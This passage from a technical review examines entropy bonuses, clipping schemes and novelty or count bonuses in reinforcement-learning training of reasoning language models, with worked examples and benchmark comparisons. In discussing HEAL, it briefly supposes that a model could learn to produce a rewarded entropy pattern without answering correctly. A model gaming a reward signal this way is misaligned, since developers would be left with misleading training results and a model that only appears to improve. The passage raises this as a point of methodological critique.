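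The relationship also varied between tasks. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, so entropy is a poor guide to performance in general. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to training without entropy control and acknowledge that other studies found different patterns. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a formula of the same form, but assumes a particular learning-rate schedule and a final model that is always right.

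### One useful token among 150,001

A uniform entropy bonus adds λH to the training objective, where λ is a coefficient and H is entropy over the whole vocabulary. It is uniform because it applies in the same way at every token position. In a simple case, a model writes a single token. One useful token has a reward of 1, and the other 150,000 have a reward of 0. The objective is then the probability of the useful token plus λ times the entropy.

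The policy that maximises this objective gives each token a probability proportional to e^(reward/λ). The useful token therefore has a weight of e^(1/λ), and each useless token has a weight of 1. The probability of the useful token is

p = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 150,000)

| Coefficient λ | Useful token | All useless tokens together | Useful token if there were only ten useless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
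| 0.05 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.36 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.9995 |

Doubling the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 turns an almost perfect policy into one that writes a useless token 87% of the time. Each useless token still has a probability of only about six in a million, but there are 150,000 of them. Training that works correctly will produce this mostly random policy, because its objective is 1.21, compared with 1 for always writing the useful token. The entropy bonus it gains is larger than the reward it loses.

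The change is abrupt because the coefficient is in an exponent. The useful token's probability drops to one half at a coefficient of 1/ln(150,000), or about 0.084. With only ten useless choices, the coefficient would have to reach 0.43. This helps explain why entropy bonuses work well in games and robotics, where a program chooses among far fewer actions.

The example is idealised, since a single token rarely decides the whole reward. A model that writes a wrong word may recover and still reach the right answer. This makes the mistake less harmful, but it also means that a smaller bonus is enough to shift probability towards useless tokens. If the model recovers from a useless token 90% of the time, choosing the useful one raises expected reward by only 0.1. A coefficient of 0.01 then has the same effect as 0.1 in the table, and the useful token's probability is again 0.13.

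When all sampled answers to a question are wrong, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the question provides no reward signal. Cui and colleagues' training program discards such questions. If a program keeps them and applies no KL penalty, the entropy bonus is the only influence left, and it pushes the model towards noise however small its coefficient.

Shen reaches a similar conclusion for complete answers. He gives an upper bound on how much reward a policy can lose to an entropy bonus. The part of this bound caused by the bonus grows with the coefficient, the maximum answer length and the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and shrinks when more answers are optimal. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, so he also ran a simulation with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

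### Small errors over long answers

A small chance of a junk token matters more in a long answer. If the chance is ε at each step, the probability that an answer of T tokens contains no junk is (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 0.1%, that probability is 0.97 for 32 tokens and 0.60 for 512. For 4,096 tokens, a modest length for a difficult mathematics problem, it is less than 0.02. Even with the apparently safe coefficient of 0.05 in the table, only 28% of 4,096-token answers would contain no junk.

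Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use this formula to explain why entropy bonuses fail in language models although they help elsewhere. The formula is idealised. It treats any junk token as fatal, although a model may ignore a stray symbol or correct itself. On the other hand, it assumes that errors are independent, when one junk token can make the next more likely by leaving the model confusing text to continue. The formula gives a reason to expect more trouble in longer answers, but its exact percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions.

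### What happened in training

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two entropy-bonus coefficients. Training remained stable at 0.001, but entropy exploded by step 40 at 0.005.

They then gave both the original model and the broken one a competition problem. For the first token, the original put nearly all its probability on a few sensible openings. The broken model spread its probability almost evenly across the whole vocabulary, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. The original then wrote coherent solution steps, while the broken model produced long strings of meaningless tokens.

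If an entropy bonus made all tokens nearly equally likely, the output would mix word fragments, punctuation, pieces of code and characters from many scripts, with no sentence structure. This differs from the nonsense that red-team models produce when a novelty reward favours odd phrases.

In the original model's solution, most tokens had low entropy because the words before them left little choice. Entropy was high mainly at words such as "Once" or "Then", where the argument could take a new direction. In the broken model's answer, it was high almost everywhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty early in an answer grows because each strange token makes the next one harder to predict.

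Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, saw a similar failure in Qwen3-4B-Base at a coefficient of 0.1. They trained it separately on easy school mathematics and on competition problems, and both times accuracy suddenly dropped while the answers became much longer. They interpret this as a sign of entropy explosion, although the plots they cite show accuracy and length, not entropy.

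This interpretation is plausible, because a model stops writing only when it samples an end marker. If that marker is one of 150,000 equally likely tokens, the model will almost always reach the length limit first. Among smaller coefficients, a larger bonus raised accuracy on the competition problems and lowered it on the easy ones, where the model presumably had less to gain from trying something new.

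The clearest evidence about length comes from Huang and colleagues, who used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They varied the entropy bonus coefficient and the maximum answer length, and compared each run with PPO without a bonus.

| Coefficient | At most 32 tokens | At most 512 tokens |
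|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Gain | No gain |
| 0.001 | Gain | 0.9 points lower |
| 0.01 | 30.0 points lower | 64.1 points lower |

At 512 tokens, the model trained without a bonus solved 64.1% of the puzzles, while the one trained with a bonus coefficient of 0.01 solved almost none. That was worse than before any reinforcement learning, when the model solved 2.5%.

The pattern was the same on ordinary mathematics problems, where the two smaller coefficients helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every coefficient lowered accuracy once the limit reached 4,096.

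The harm an entropy bonus does over long answers depends on the size of its coefficient. At 0.001, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four of Huang and colleagues' main tests on mathematics and Countdown, which used two model sizes and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Their conclusion that the bonus makes valid reasoning "statistically impossible" over long answers describes the run at 0.01 well, but it is too strong as a general claim.

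A coefficient small enough to be safe usually achieves little. In Cui and colleagues' tests, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, a run with a uniform bonus averaged 44.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2% without one.

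Jin and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made their model more confident in both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. Small entropy bonuses, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002, reduced this overconfidence, while a negative coefficient, which rewards certainty, made it worse.

High entropy doesn't guarantee exploration, even when the text is readable. In a Qwen3-8B run described in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, raising the upper clipping limit prevented entropy collapse, but accuracy still stopped improving later. Early in training, the tokens at high-entropy positions were varied and included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second thought. Later they were mostly routine connecting words such as "so" and "let".

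### Why coefficients don't carry over

An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady for Cui and colleagues but made it explode for Jiang and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Jiang and colleagues build their method on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 in GRPO and 0.875 in Dr. GRPO, so the same entropy bonus is about three times as strong relative to the reward in Dr. GRPO.

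Researchers also calculate entropy in different ways. Jiang and colleagues average it over the tokens of each answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a token average from a standard software package, with a coefficient of 0.001. Shen's theory uses the sum over the whole answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.001 on the sum is equivalent to a coefficient of 1 on the average. The coefficients in the one-token example therefore show how suddenly the balance can tip, but they aren't recommended settings for a real model.

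The effect of a bonus also depends on the model's entropy before training, which Zhang and colleagues found varied greatly with the model, the training questions and the sampling temperature. A bonus that prevents collapse in a low-entropy model may make a higher-entropy one produce noise. Clipping limits and the number of updates per batch also change how strongly ordinary training lowers entropy, and so how large a bonus is needed to offset it.

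A coefficient may stop working even within one run. When Shen trained a model using GRPO with a constant bonus, entropy was stable at first but began to fluctuate wildly after step 200, and accuracy stopped improving. A 100-step test of that coefficient would not have revealed the problem.

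## Selective control of entropy in reasoning models

A uniform entropy bonus applies to every token in the vocabulary at every point in the text, so a bonus large enough to prevent collapse can also fill the text with junk. Researchers have since tried to intervene only where training removes entropy or where variety could be useful. These interventions usually keep entropy up, but they improve accuracy much less reliably. The few studies that sort correct solutions by approach find that training still narrows the range of approaches.

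### Limiting the updates that lower entropy most

Cui and colleagues found that a tiny share of tokens has a very high covariance between log-probability and advantage, and they proposed two ways to limit their effect on training. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but penalises the policy for moving away from the version that generated the answers. In the KL-Cov settings that Liu and colleagues list, the penalty applies to 0.02% of tokens.

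A token's score is the product of two differences, its log-probability minus the batch average and its advantage minus the batch average. Suppose six of eight equally long answers are correct. Tokens in correct answers have an advantage of 0.58 and tokens in wrong ones have −1.73, so the average advantage is zero. The table uses an assumed average log-probability of −0.3.

| Token | Probability | Advantage | Score |
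|---|---|---|---|
| Routine word in a correct answer | 99% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Unusual step in a correct answer | 5% | 0.58 | −1.56 |
| Routine word in a wrong answer | 99% | −1.73 | −0.50 |
| Unusual step in a wrong answer | 1% | −1.73 | 7.46 |

A routine word in a correct answer can't score highly, because its log-probability is at most 0.3 above the average. The average of 5.65 that Cui and colleagues measured in the top 0.02% therefore probably came mostly from rare tokens in wrong answers. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) later reported a result that fits this explanation in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 92% of the positive covariance within wrong answers, but only 10% within correct ones.

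Clip-Cov and KL-Cov thus seem mainly to prevent training from making an unusual step even rarer because it appeared in a wrong answer. This is reasonable because the step may have been sound and the mistake may have come later. But it addresses only part of the collapse in entropy, which was greatest when Jin and colleagues trained only on correct answers.

Cui and colleagues got their best results with Qwen2.5-32B. Its average scores across seven mathematics benchmarks were 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with a higher upper clipping limit, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library. KL-Cov's largest gains over GRPO, about 15 points each, were on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and 2025. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only about two points.

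These averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores listed beside them. For the larger model, the plain means are 45.2%, 46.5%, 50.6% and 51.6%, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For the smaller model, the plain means put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov instead of slightly behind. Clip-Cov also scored slightly below GRPO on AMC at both sizes, although the page claims improvements on every benchmark.

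Other researchers got smaller gains or none. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured an average accuracy of 45.0% with GRPO, 45.0% with Clip-Cov and 43.5% with KL-Cov. Jiang and colleagues used the same model and measured 44.2% with the baseline, 43.0% with Clip-Cov and 44.5% with KL-Cov. Neither group tested a 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger gains at that size may be real.

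### Changing the clipping limits and the weight of correct answers

DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, a change known as clip-higher. This allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens in correct answers.

The lower limit also acts mainly on rare tokens. A drop in logit that cuts a 1% token's probability by 22% would cut a 90% token's probability by only about 3%. The lower limit therefore protects rare tokens from disappearing, and tightening it should preserve entropy.

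*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* isolates these effects mathematically by assuming random rewards. To a first approximation, such rewards have no average effect on entropy, so only clipping changes it. The directions of the effects depend on the policy putting most of its probability on a few tokens, as language models typically do.

Jin and colleagues tightened the lower limit from 20% to 12%. Entropy at the end of training rose from 0.018 to 0.047, but average accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.2%, and pass@64 also fell slightly.

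They also proposed a more direct remedy, which gives tokens with positive advantages less weight in training. The weight starts at zero, so the model at first learns only from its mistakes. After each step, the weight falls by 0.05 if entropy is below a target of 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise, staying between zero and one. This held entropy near the target and gave an average accuracy of 45.7%.

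A control experiment makes the choice of tokens look less important. When Jin and colleagues dropped a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens from each update, average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov. However, Clip-Cov did better on pass@64, at 75.8% against 73.1%.

### A bonus only for plausible tokens at uncertain points

Jiang and colleagues kept the entropy bonus but restricted where it applies. Their method, SIREN, adds three steps to an ordinary update. The numbers below are invented.

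1. **Ignore implausible tokens.** At one point in a solution, three sensible words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, and 150,000 useless tokens share the other 5%. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 90%. That leaves the three sensible words, rescaled to 53%, 32% and 16%. Entropy over the whole vocabulary would be 1.74, with 43% of it from the useless tokens. Entropy over the three words is 0.99.
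2. **Ignore routine positions.** The program repeats this calculation throughout the answer and keeps only the positions with the highest entropy, such as the top 20%. In a 1,000-token answer, 200 positions remain, mostly where the argument could take a different direction.
3. **Compare with the starting level.** Suppose the average entropy at these positions is now 0.6 and was 0.8 before training. The program subtracts β(0.6 − 0.8)² from the training objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

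The update then combines the usual push towards correct answers with a push to raise entropy at the selected positions. The second push is as strong as an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.4β. It shrinks to zero when entropy returns to 0.8 and reverses if entropy rises further. The entropy calculation excludes the useless tokens, so moving probability to them from a sensible word no longer adds to the bonus directly.

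SIREN averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% without a bonus. The improvement was larger when the most common answer from several attempts counted as the model's answer. SIREN then scored 54.6%, against 49.8% for the next-best method, which trains only on high-entropy tokens. Much of this lead comes from small test sets. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it amounts to two of the 30 problems in each set.

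Two other methods restrict the entropy bonus in a similar way. TRE, from Huang and colleagues, applies it only to tokens that are already plausible under the model. Shen's AEnt calculates it over a reduced set of tokens and adjusts its coefficient automatically. None of these restrictions ensures that the plausible tokens lead to different ways of solving a problem.

### Adjusting the coefficient and adding entropy to the advantage

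A program can also adjust the coefficient of an ordinary entropy bonus during training. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the bonus applies only while entropy is below a target. The coefficient rises by a fixed amount after each step below the target and falls by the same amount after each step at or above it. Researchers don't have to choose one coefficient for the whole run, but they still have to choose the target. Lowering the target from the model's starting level of about 0.37 to 0.2 reduced average accuracy from 45.4% to 43.1%, well below GRPO's accuracy.

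*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng et al., 2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, so a token gets more credit if the model was uncertain when it chose it. The training algorithm treats this term as a constant, so it doesn't directly optimize for higher entropy. The extra credit makes the chosen token more likely next time, which can reduce that uncertainty.

This may be why the method did not prevent collapse when Jin and colleagues tested it. Entropy ended at 0.017, slightly lower than with GRPO. Average accuracy was still among the best in their comparison, at 45.5%, but the method scored below the baseline in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

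### Similar entropy, different results

The next table shows Jin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. All methods made four updates per batch of answers unless otherwise stated.

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
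| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Less weight on positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |

Four methods ended with entropy close to 0.2, yet their accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 45.7% and their pass@64 from 72.1% to 75.8%. The way a method preserves entropy evidently matters as well as the amount. Making fewer updates from each batch raised pass@64 about as much as KL-Cov did.

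Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when training with very little data. Their method, HEAL, combines 32 questions from the target subject with 384 selected common-sense questions, and adds a reward based on how entropy rises and falls during an answer. An answer in the target subject earns 1 point if its entropy pattern is closer to at least one common-sense answer's pattern than to any other target-subject answer's pattern.

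With HEAL, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average programming score of 41.3%, compared with 34.6% from the 32 questions alone and 39.2% from 1,000 programming questions. In medicine, HEAL did worse than the larger dataset. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.4% with HEAL and 63.9% with 1,000 questions.

Liu and colleagues also tested clip-higher, KL-Cov and training only on high-entropy tokens. These methods kept entropy at moderate levels but scored lower than HEAL in medicine, physics and programming. They conclude that good performance depends on how entropy changes over time, not just on holding it at a certain level.

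The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two of the methods may have had no effect. If the listed settings are complete, there is only one update per batch. During that update, the policy is still the one that wrote the answers, so clip-higher has nothing to clip and KL-Cov's penalty, as the paper defines it, does nothing.

HEAL also rewards the preferred entropy pattern as much as a correct answer, so a wrong answer with the pattern earns the same reward as a correct answer without it. The gains in accuracy suggest that this did not ruin training, but a model could learn to produce the pattern just to earn the reward, whether or not it helps the model answer correctly.

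### New methods or new wording

Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves within 64 attempts, gives a first indication of what the preserved entropy contains. On MATH500, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 95.6%. GRPO reduced this to 90.8%, while Clip-Cov kept it at 95.8%. Clip-Cov also avoided a loss of about five points on the university-level Minerva problems. Rewording wrong solutions can't solve more problems, so some of the preserved variety was useful. But most of it seems to be access to solutions the original model could already find.

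The benefit did not extend to other subjects. On programming and instruction following, average pass@64 was 55.3% before training, 52.5% after GRPO and 51.8% after Clip-Cov. Clip-higher left the model with much more entropy but a lower score of 49.3%.

Pass@64 can't distinguish one correct method from several, and neither can semantic entropy as defined in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. Semantic entropy measures how evenly answers are spread across groups with the same meaning, and the paper puts two solutions in the same group if they reach the same final answer. Eight correct solutions using eight different methods therefore have a semantic entropy of zero. Eight different wrong answers, if equally probable, have a semantic entropy of log 8, or 2.08.

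That definition suits the paper's purpose of ordering the training questions by difficulty. Its method, SENT, starts with questions on which the model's answers agree and moves on to those on which they differ. It also applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, and a stronger one to those with high covariance. The paper reports better results than other entropy methods on six benchmarks, but its semantic entropy does not measure variety in how the model solves a question.

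Yu and colleagues measured that variety more directly. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with six methods and grouped the correct solutions by core strategy, using an automatic procedure that they checked against human judgements. They calculated the effective number of strategies, which takes into account how often the model uses each one. Three equally common strategies give an effective number of 3, but if one accounts for 80% of solutions and the other two for 10% each, the effective number is 1.9.

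The next table gives the effective number after training as a percentage of the original model's, together with pass@64 on MATH500.

| Method | Strategies kept, 3B | Strategies kept, 7B | Pass@64, 3B | Pass@64, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 100% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 94.2% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 88.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.5% | 93.2% | – |
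| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

No method increased the effective number of strategies. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov kept this number slightly higher than GRPO did, while DAPO, which includes clip-higher, kept it slightly lower. EP-GRPO, which uses entropy to adjust how much credit each token gets, kept it highest, but two of the study's three researchers had helped develop that method. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

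Entropy did not predict how many strategies survived. In the 3-billion-parameter runs, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and kept 96.0% of strategies, while KL-Cov had more entropy late in training and kept 94.8%. Very low entropy did coincide with a clear loss under GTPO, which drove entropy almost to zero early in training and had the worst results in all four columns.

Clip-Cov is designed to prevent collapse, but it also destabilised training at the larger size. After step 3,600, the model began to hit the length limit without giving a final answer, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell to 0.2% by step 4,000. The figure for its strategies comes from before this failure.

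In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that training narrows the range of methods, though they did not test entropy controls. They used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. It agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, while human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem, Qwen2.5-3B used an average of 2.30 approaches before GRPO and 1.79 afterwards.

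One tested method rewarded differences in wording. The resulting text became more varied later in training, but 80.6% of the increase came from variation between solutions that used the same approach. An entropy bonus could well have a similar effect, because it doesn't distinguish a choice of method from a choice of wording.

A model that loses approaches can solve fewer problems. Lee and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model either one or four approaches to each problem, with 16 attempts per problem in both cases. At least one attempt was correct for 81.7% of problems with one approach and 86.2% with four.

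Some of the lost variety is in meaning as well as style. *BODHI* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. In four model families, the reinforcement-learning models had less entropy when choosing between continuations with different meanings. In a maze task, they had learned to avoid illegal moves, which is a useful loss of entropy. But with illegal moves blocked for both kinds of model, the distilled model scored 62.6 and the reinforcement-learning model 39.2, which suggests that the reinforcement-learning model had also stopped trying some legal routes.

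### Control or symptom

The best argument for controlling entropy is that a model can't learn from a solution it never tries. A useful first step with a probability of 1% has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. If its probability falls to 0.01%, that chance drops to 0.6%. Preventing this decline means the model can still try the step and be rewarded for it later. The higher pass@64 with Clip-Cov suggests that this sometimes helps.

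Entropy can also accompany useful changes in behaviour. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares models that solve tasks by issuing computer commands. The models with higher entropy began with more varied commands and changed tactics more often when stuck. However, the paper describes the varied first commands as a correlate of entropy rather than the main source of success.

The opposing argument is that entropy mostly reflects what the model has learned. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest possible entropy falls as reward rises, and falls faster when there are few distinct correct solutions. Once the model is always right, its entropy over complete answers can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of correct solutions it knows. That maximum is zero for one solution and 2.3 for ten, and adding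 randomness doesn't raise it.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) found that rewarding unusual solution ideas kept entropy higher than ordinary training did, so entropy can be a by-product of substantive variety. But higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean substantive variety. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary entropy can't distinguish many correct strategies from many different wrong answers.

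Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers generally had higher entropy per token than correct ones, even among answers to the same questions. Entropy can therefore fall just because a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose correct answers have an average entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, overall entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.24, although neither group has become less varied.

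Entropy is therefore useful as a warning when it approaches zero, but a poor target to maximise. To test whether entropy causes variety of method, researchers would need to hold it at several levels with the same algorithm, repeat each run and sort the correct solutions by strategy. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they changed the algorithm and the entropy together. *EliteReplay* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the number of different correct strategies among k attempts. This number rises when a model finds a second correct strategy, which pass@k doesn't capture, and it isn't raised by new wordings of the same solution, as entropy is.

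## Curiosity and count bonuses for chains of reasoning

Developers can also reward a whole line of reasoning for being unfamiliar, instead of adding randomness to the choice of the next word. The idea comes from game-playing programs, which may need a long sequence of exact moves before they earn any points. Random moves almost never produce such a sequence, so researchers give the program a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen. A common bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the program has reached that situation, including the current visit, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

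Count bonuses don't carry over directly to reasoning, because the situation includes everything the model has written so far, and two long solutions are hardly ever identical. Every answer would have a count of one and earn the same bonus, which GRPO would cancel by subtracting the group's average. In September and October 2025, four research groups proposed replacements for exact counts and reported better results in mathematics. Three of them also found that their bonus had no effect or was harmful without a particular safeguard.

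### Counting similar answers together

To count similar answers together, a program needs a vector for each answer. It can get one from the language model, which computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state before choosing each token. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer gives a single vector, called an embedding.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried using such embeddings to count similar answers. They multiplied each embedding by a random matrix and kept only the signs, which sorted the answers into buckets. Each answer's bonus depended on how many earlier answers were in its bucket. Most answers landed in the same bucket or neighbouring ones, so the counts did little to identify rare answers. Dai and colleagues concluded that sentence embeddings barely separate different patterns of reasoning.

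That conclusion may be too broad, because Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, got useful results from averaged hidden states. Their bonus for an answer with embedding h is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h₈h₈ᵀ

for a group of eight answers. I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose seven of the eight have the same embedding, the eighth is at a right angle to it, and all have length 1. With λ close to zero, each of the seven earns 1/7 and the eighth earns 1, so the formula works like one divided by a count.

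The formula also discounts what the answers have in common. Answers to one question may share a large part of their embeddings, and Σ is large in that direction, so the shared part adds little to the bonus. With random signs, the shared part could determine nearly every sign and send all the answers to the same bucket. This may explain why similar embeddings failed in one study and worked in the other. But the formula depends heavily on λ. Tuyls and colleagues shorten the embeddings to 512 numbers, and eight vectors of that length will almost always be linearly independent. If λ is too small, all eight bonuses will be close to 1, however similar the vectors are.

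Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. They sampled many answers to each question and used its formula to pick a varied few to check. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this made the search for a correct answer over 50% more efficient than picking at random on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. This is good evidence for the formula, because the model had no chance to learn to exploit it.

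They then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the model trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. The bonus also kept the trained model from doing worse than the untrained one when both got many attempts, as usually happens. A rival method called Unlikeliness did slightly better on AIME 2024 with fewer than 64 attempts.

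### How a tiny bonus can drive the whole update

Tuyls and colleagues' formula adds the bonus to every answer's reward, right or wrong. This can be risky in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong and get a reward of 0. Without a bonus, every advantage would be zero. The table shows the effect of adding small bonuses with a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.0112.

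| Wrong answer | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.03 | 1.34 |

Training now makes answer D more likely, although D is wrong. D's advantage is not far below the 1.73 that a single correct answer among four would get without a bonus. A smaller bonus coefficient doesn't help, because making all four bonuses a hundred times smaller would shrink the standard deviation by the same factor and leave the advantages almost the same.

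The effect is much weaker when a group contains both right and wrong answers. With two of each, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a bonus of 0.03 changes an advantage by no more than about 0.06. The bonus therefore has the most influence on questions the model can't yet solve, where nothing else distinguishes the answers.

That influence could be useful, because a question may need an unusual approach when all the usual ones fail. But an answer can be unusual because it is long, confused or meaningless, and the correctness check gives such an answer the same score as a promising failed attempt. Dr. GRPO skips the division, which would keep the four advantages between −0.015 and 0.015. Developers can also add the bonus after the division or give it only to correct answers.

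### Surprise and disagreement

After the failure of their bucket counts, Dai and colleagues turned to two other signals. The first is how improbable the model found its own answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

Here π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, and T is the number of tokens. Policy entropy at a given point doesn't depend on which token the model draws, but B does. A mistake made with high confidence therefore gets a smaller bonus than one made with low confidence.

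Incoherent text would score highest on this measure, so Dai and colleagues cap it. With a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and with their settings, the new reward is

r + ω · min(1/3, B)

where ω is a weight that can change during training. An answer reaches the cap once its tokens have a typical probability of 72% or less. Gibberish thus earns no more than a readable answer with a few unusual steps.

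Dai and colleagues point out that the cap keeps a wrong answer's reward negative. In GRPO, though, the answer's advantage can still be positive. If all the answers in a group are wrong and ω is 1, their rewards lie between −1 and −0.67, and those above the group's average get positive advantages, just like answers C and D. Unless the training program discards such groups, training can still reinforce gibberish, even though the cap limits its bonus.

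The second signal comes from PPO's value function. Dai and colleagues gave it several outputs, called heads, that each make a prediction. The bonus is the standard deviation of these predictions, because the text is probably unfamiliar where the heads disagree. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a bonus of 0.22 before scaling, and identical predictions give zero.

In a simplified setting, Dai and colleagues prove that this disagreement is proportional to a standard count bonus. The proof assumes that each head trains on a different random sample of the data. Its constant of proportionality includes √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the share of the data each head trains on. This factor is zero when every head trains on all the data, as in their main runs with two and four heads. Any disagreement in those runs must have come from something else, such as the heads' random starting values, so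 the proof doesn't explain the results.

When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO, the surprise bonus raised its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. With PPO, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.5% using four heads and 48.6% using 16, but using two heads made almost no difference.

The gain from the surprise bonus depended on reducing it during training:

| Surprise bonus | Average accuracy | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
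|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Gradual linear decrease | 48.7% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Gradual cosine decrease | 49.7% | 44.9% | 40.7% |
| High at first, then abruptly removed | 50.6% | 48.5% | 40.3% |

A constant bonus left average accuracy unchanged and lowered pass@16, which exploration should raise, by about one problem in each AIME set. Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used for their main result, so the 2.4-point gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be on new problems.

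### Estimated counts and the trouble with Python

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) still counts visits, but estimates the counts with random coin flips. Each time the model reaches a point in a solution, a program tosses 20 coins, records heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a second network to predict the results. No network can predict a coin toss, so its best guess for each coin is the average of all the tosses recorded for that point. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the square is 1/n on average. The second network works from the language model's hidden states, so it gives similar estimates for similar texts even if it has never seen the exact wording.

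The method, called MERCI, then combines these estimates over a whole solution. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, as Yang and colleagues note, so the model has no uncertainty about the result of its next step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only uncertainty about reward remains. They derive an upper limit on this uncertainty for a whole solution by adding the variances of its steps, and then take the square root. A solution with 100 steps, each with a variance of 1, gets a value of 10. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 100 and favour long solutions much more. In practice, MERCI also divides the sum by the solution's length before taking the root, so a solution gains nothing from length alone.

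The derivation only loosely supports the bonus. It concerns uncertainty about the reward at each step, but on mathematics problems the reward at every step before the last is known to be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they use novelty as a stand-in for this uncertainty.

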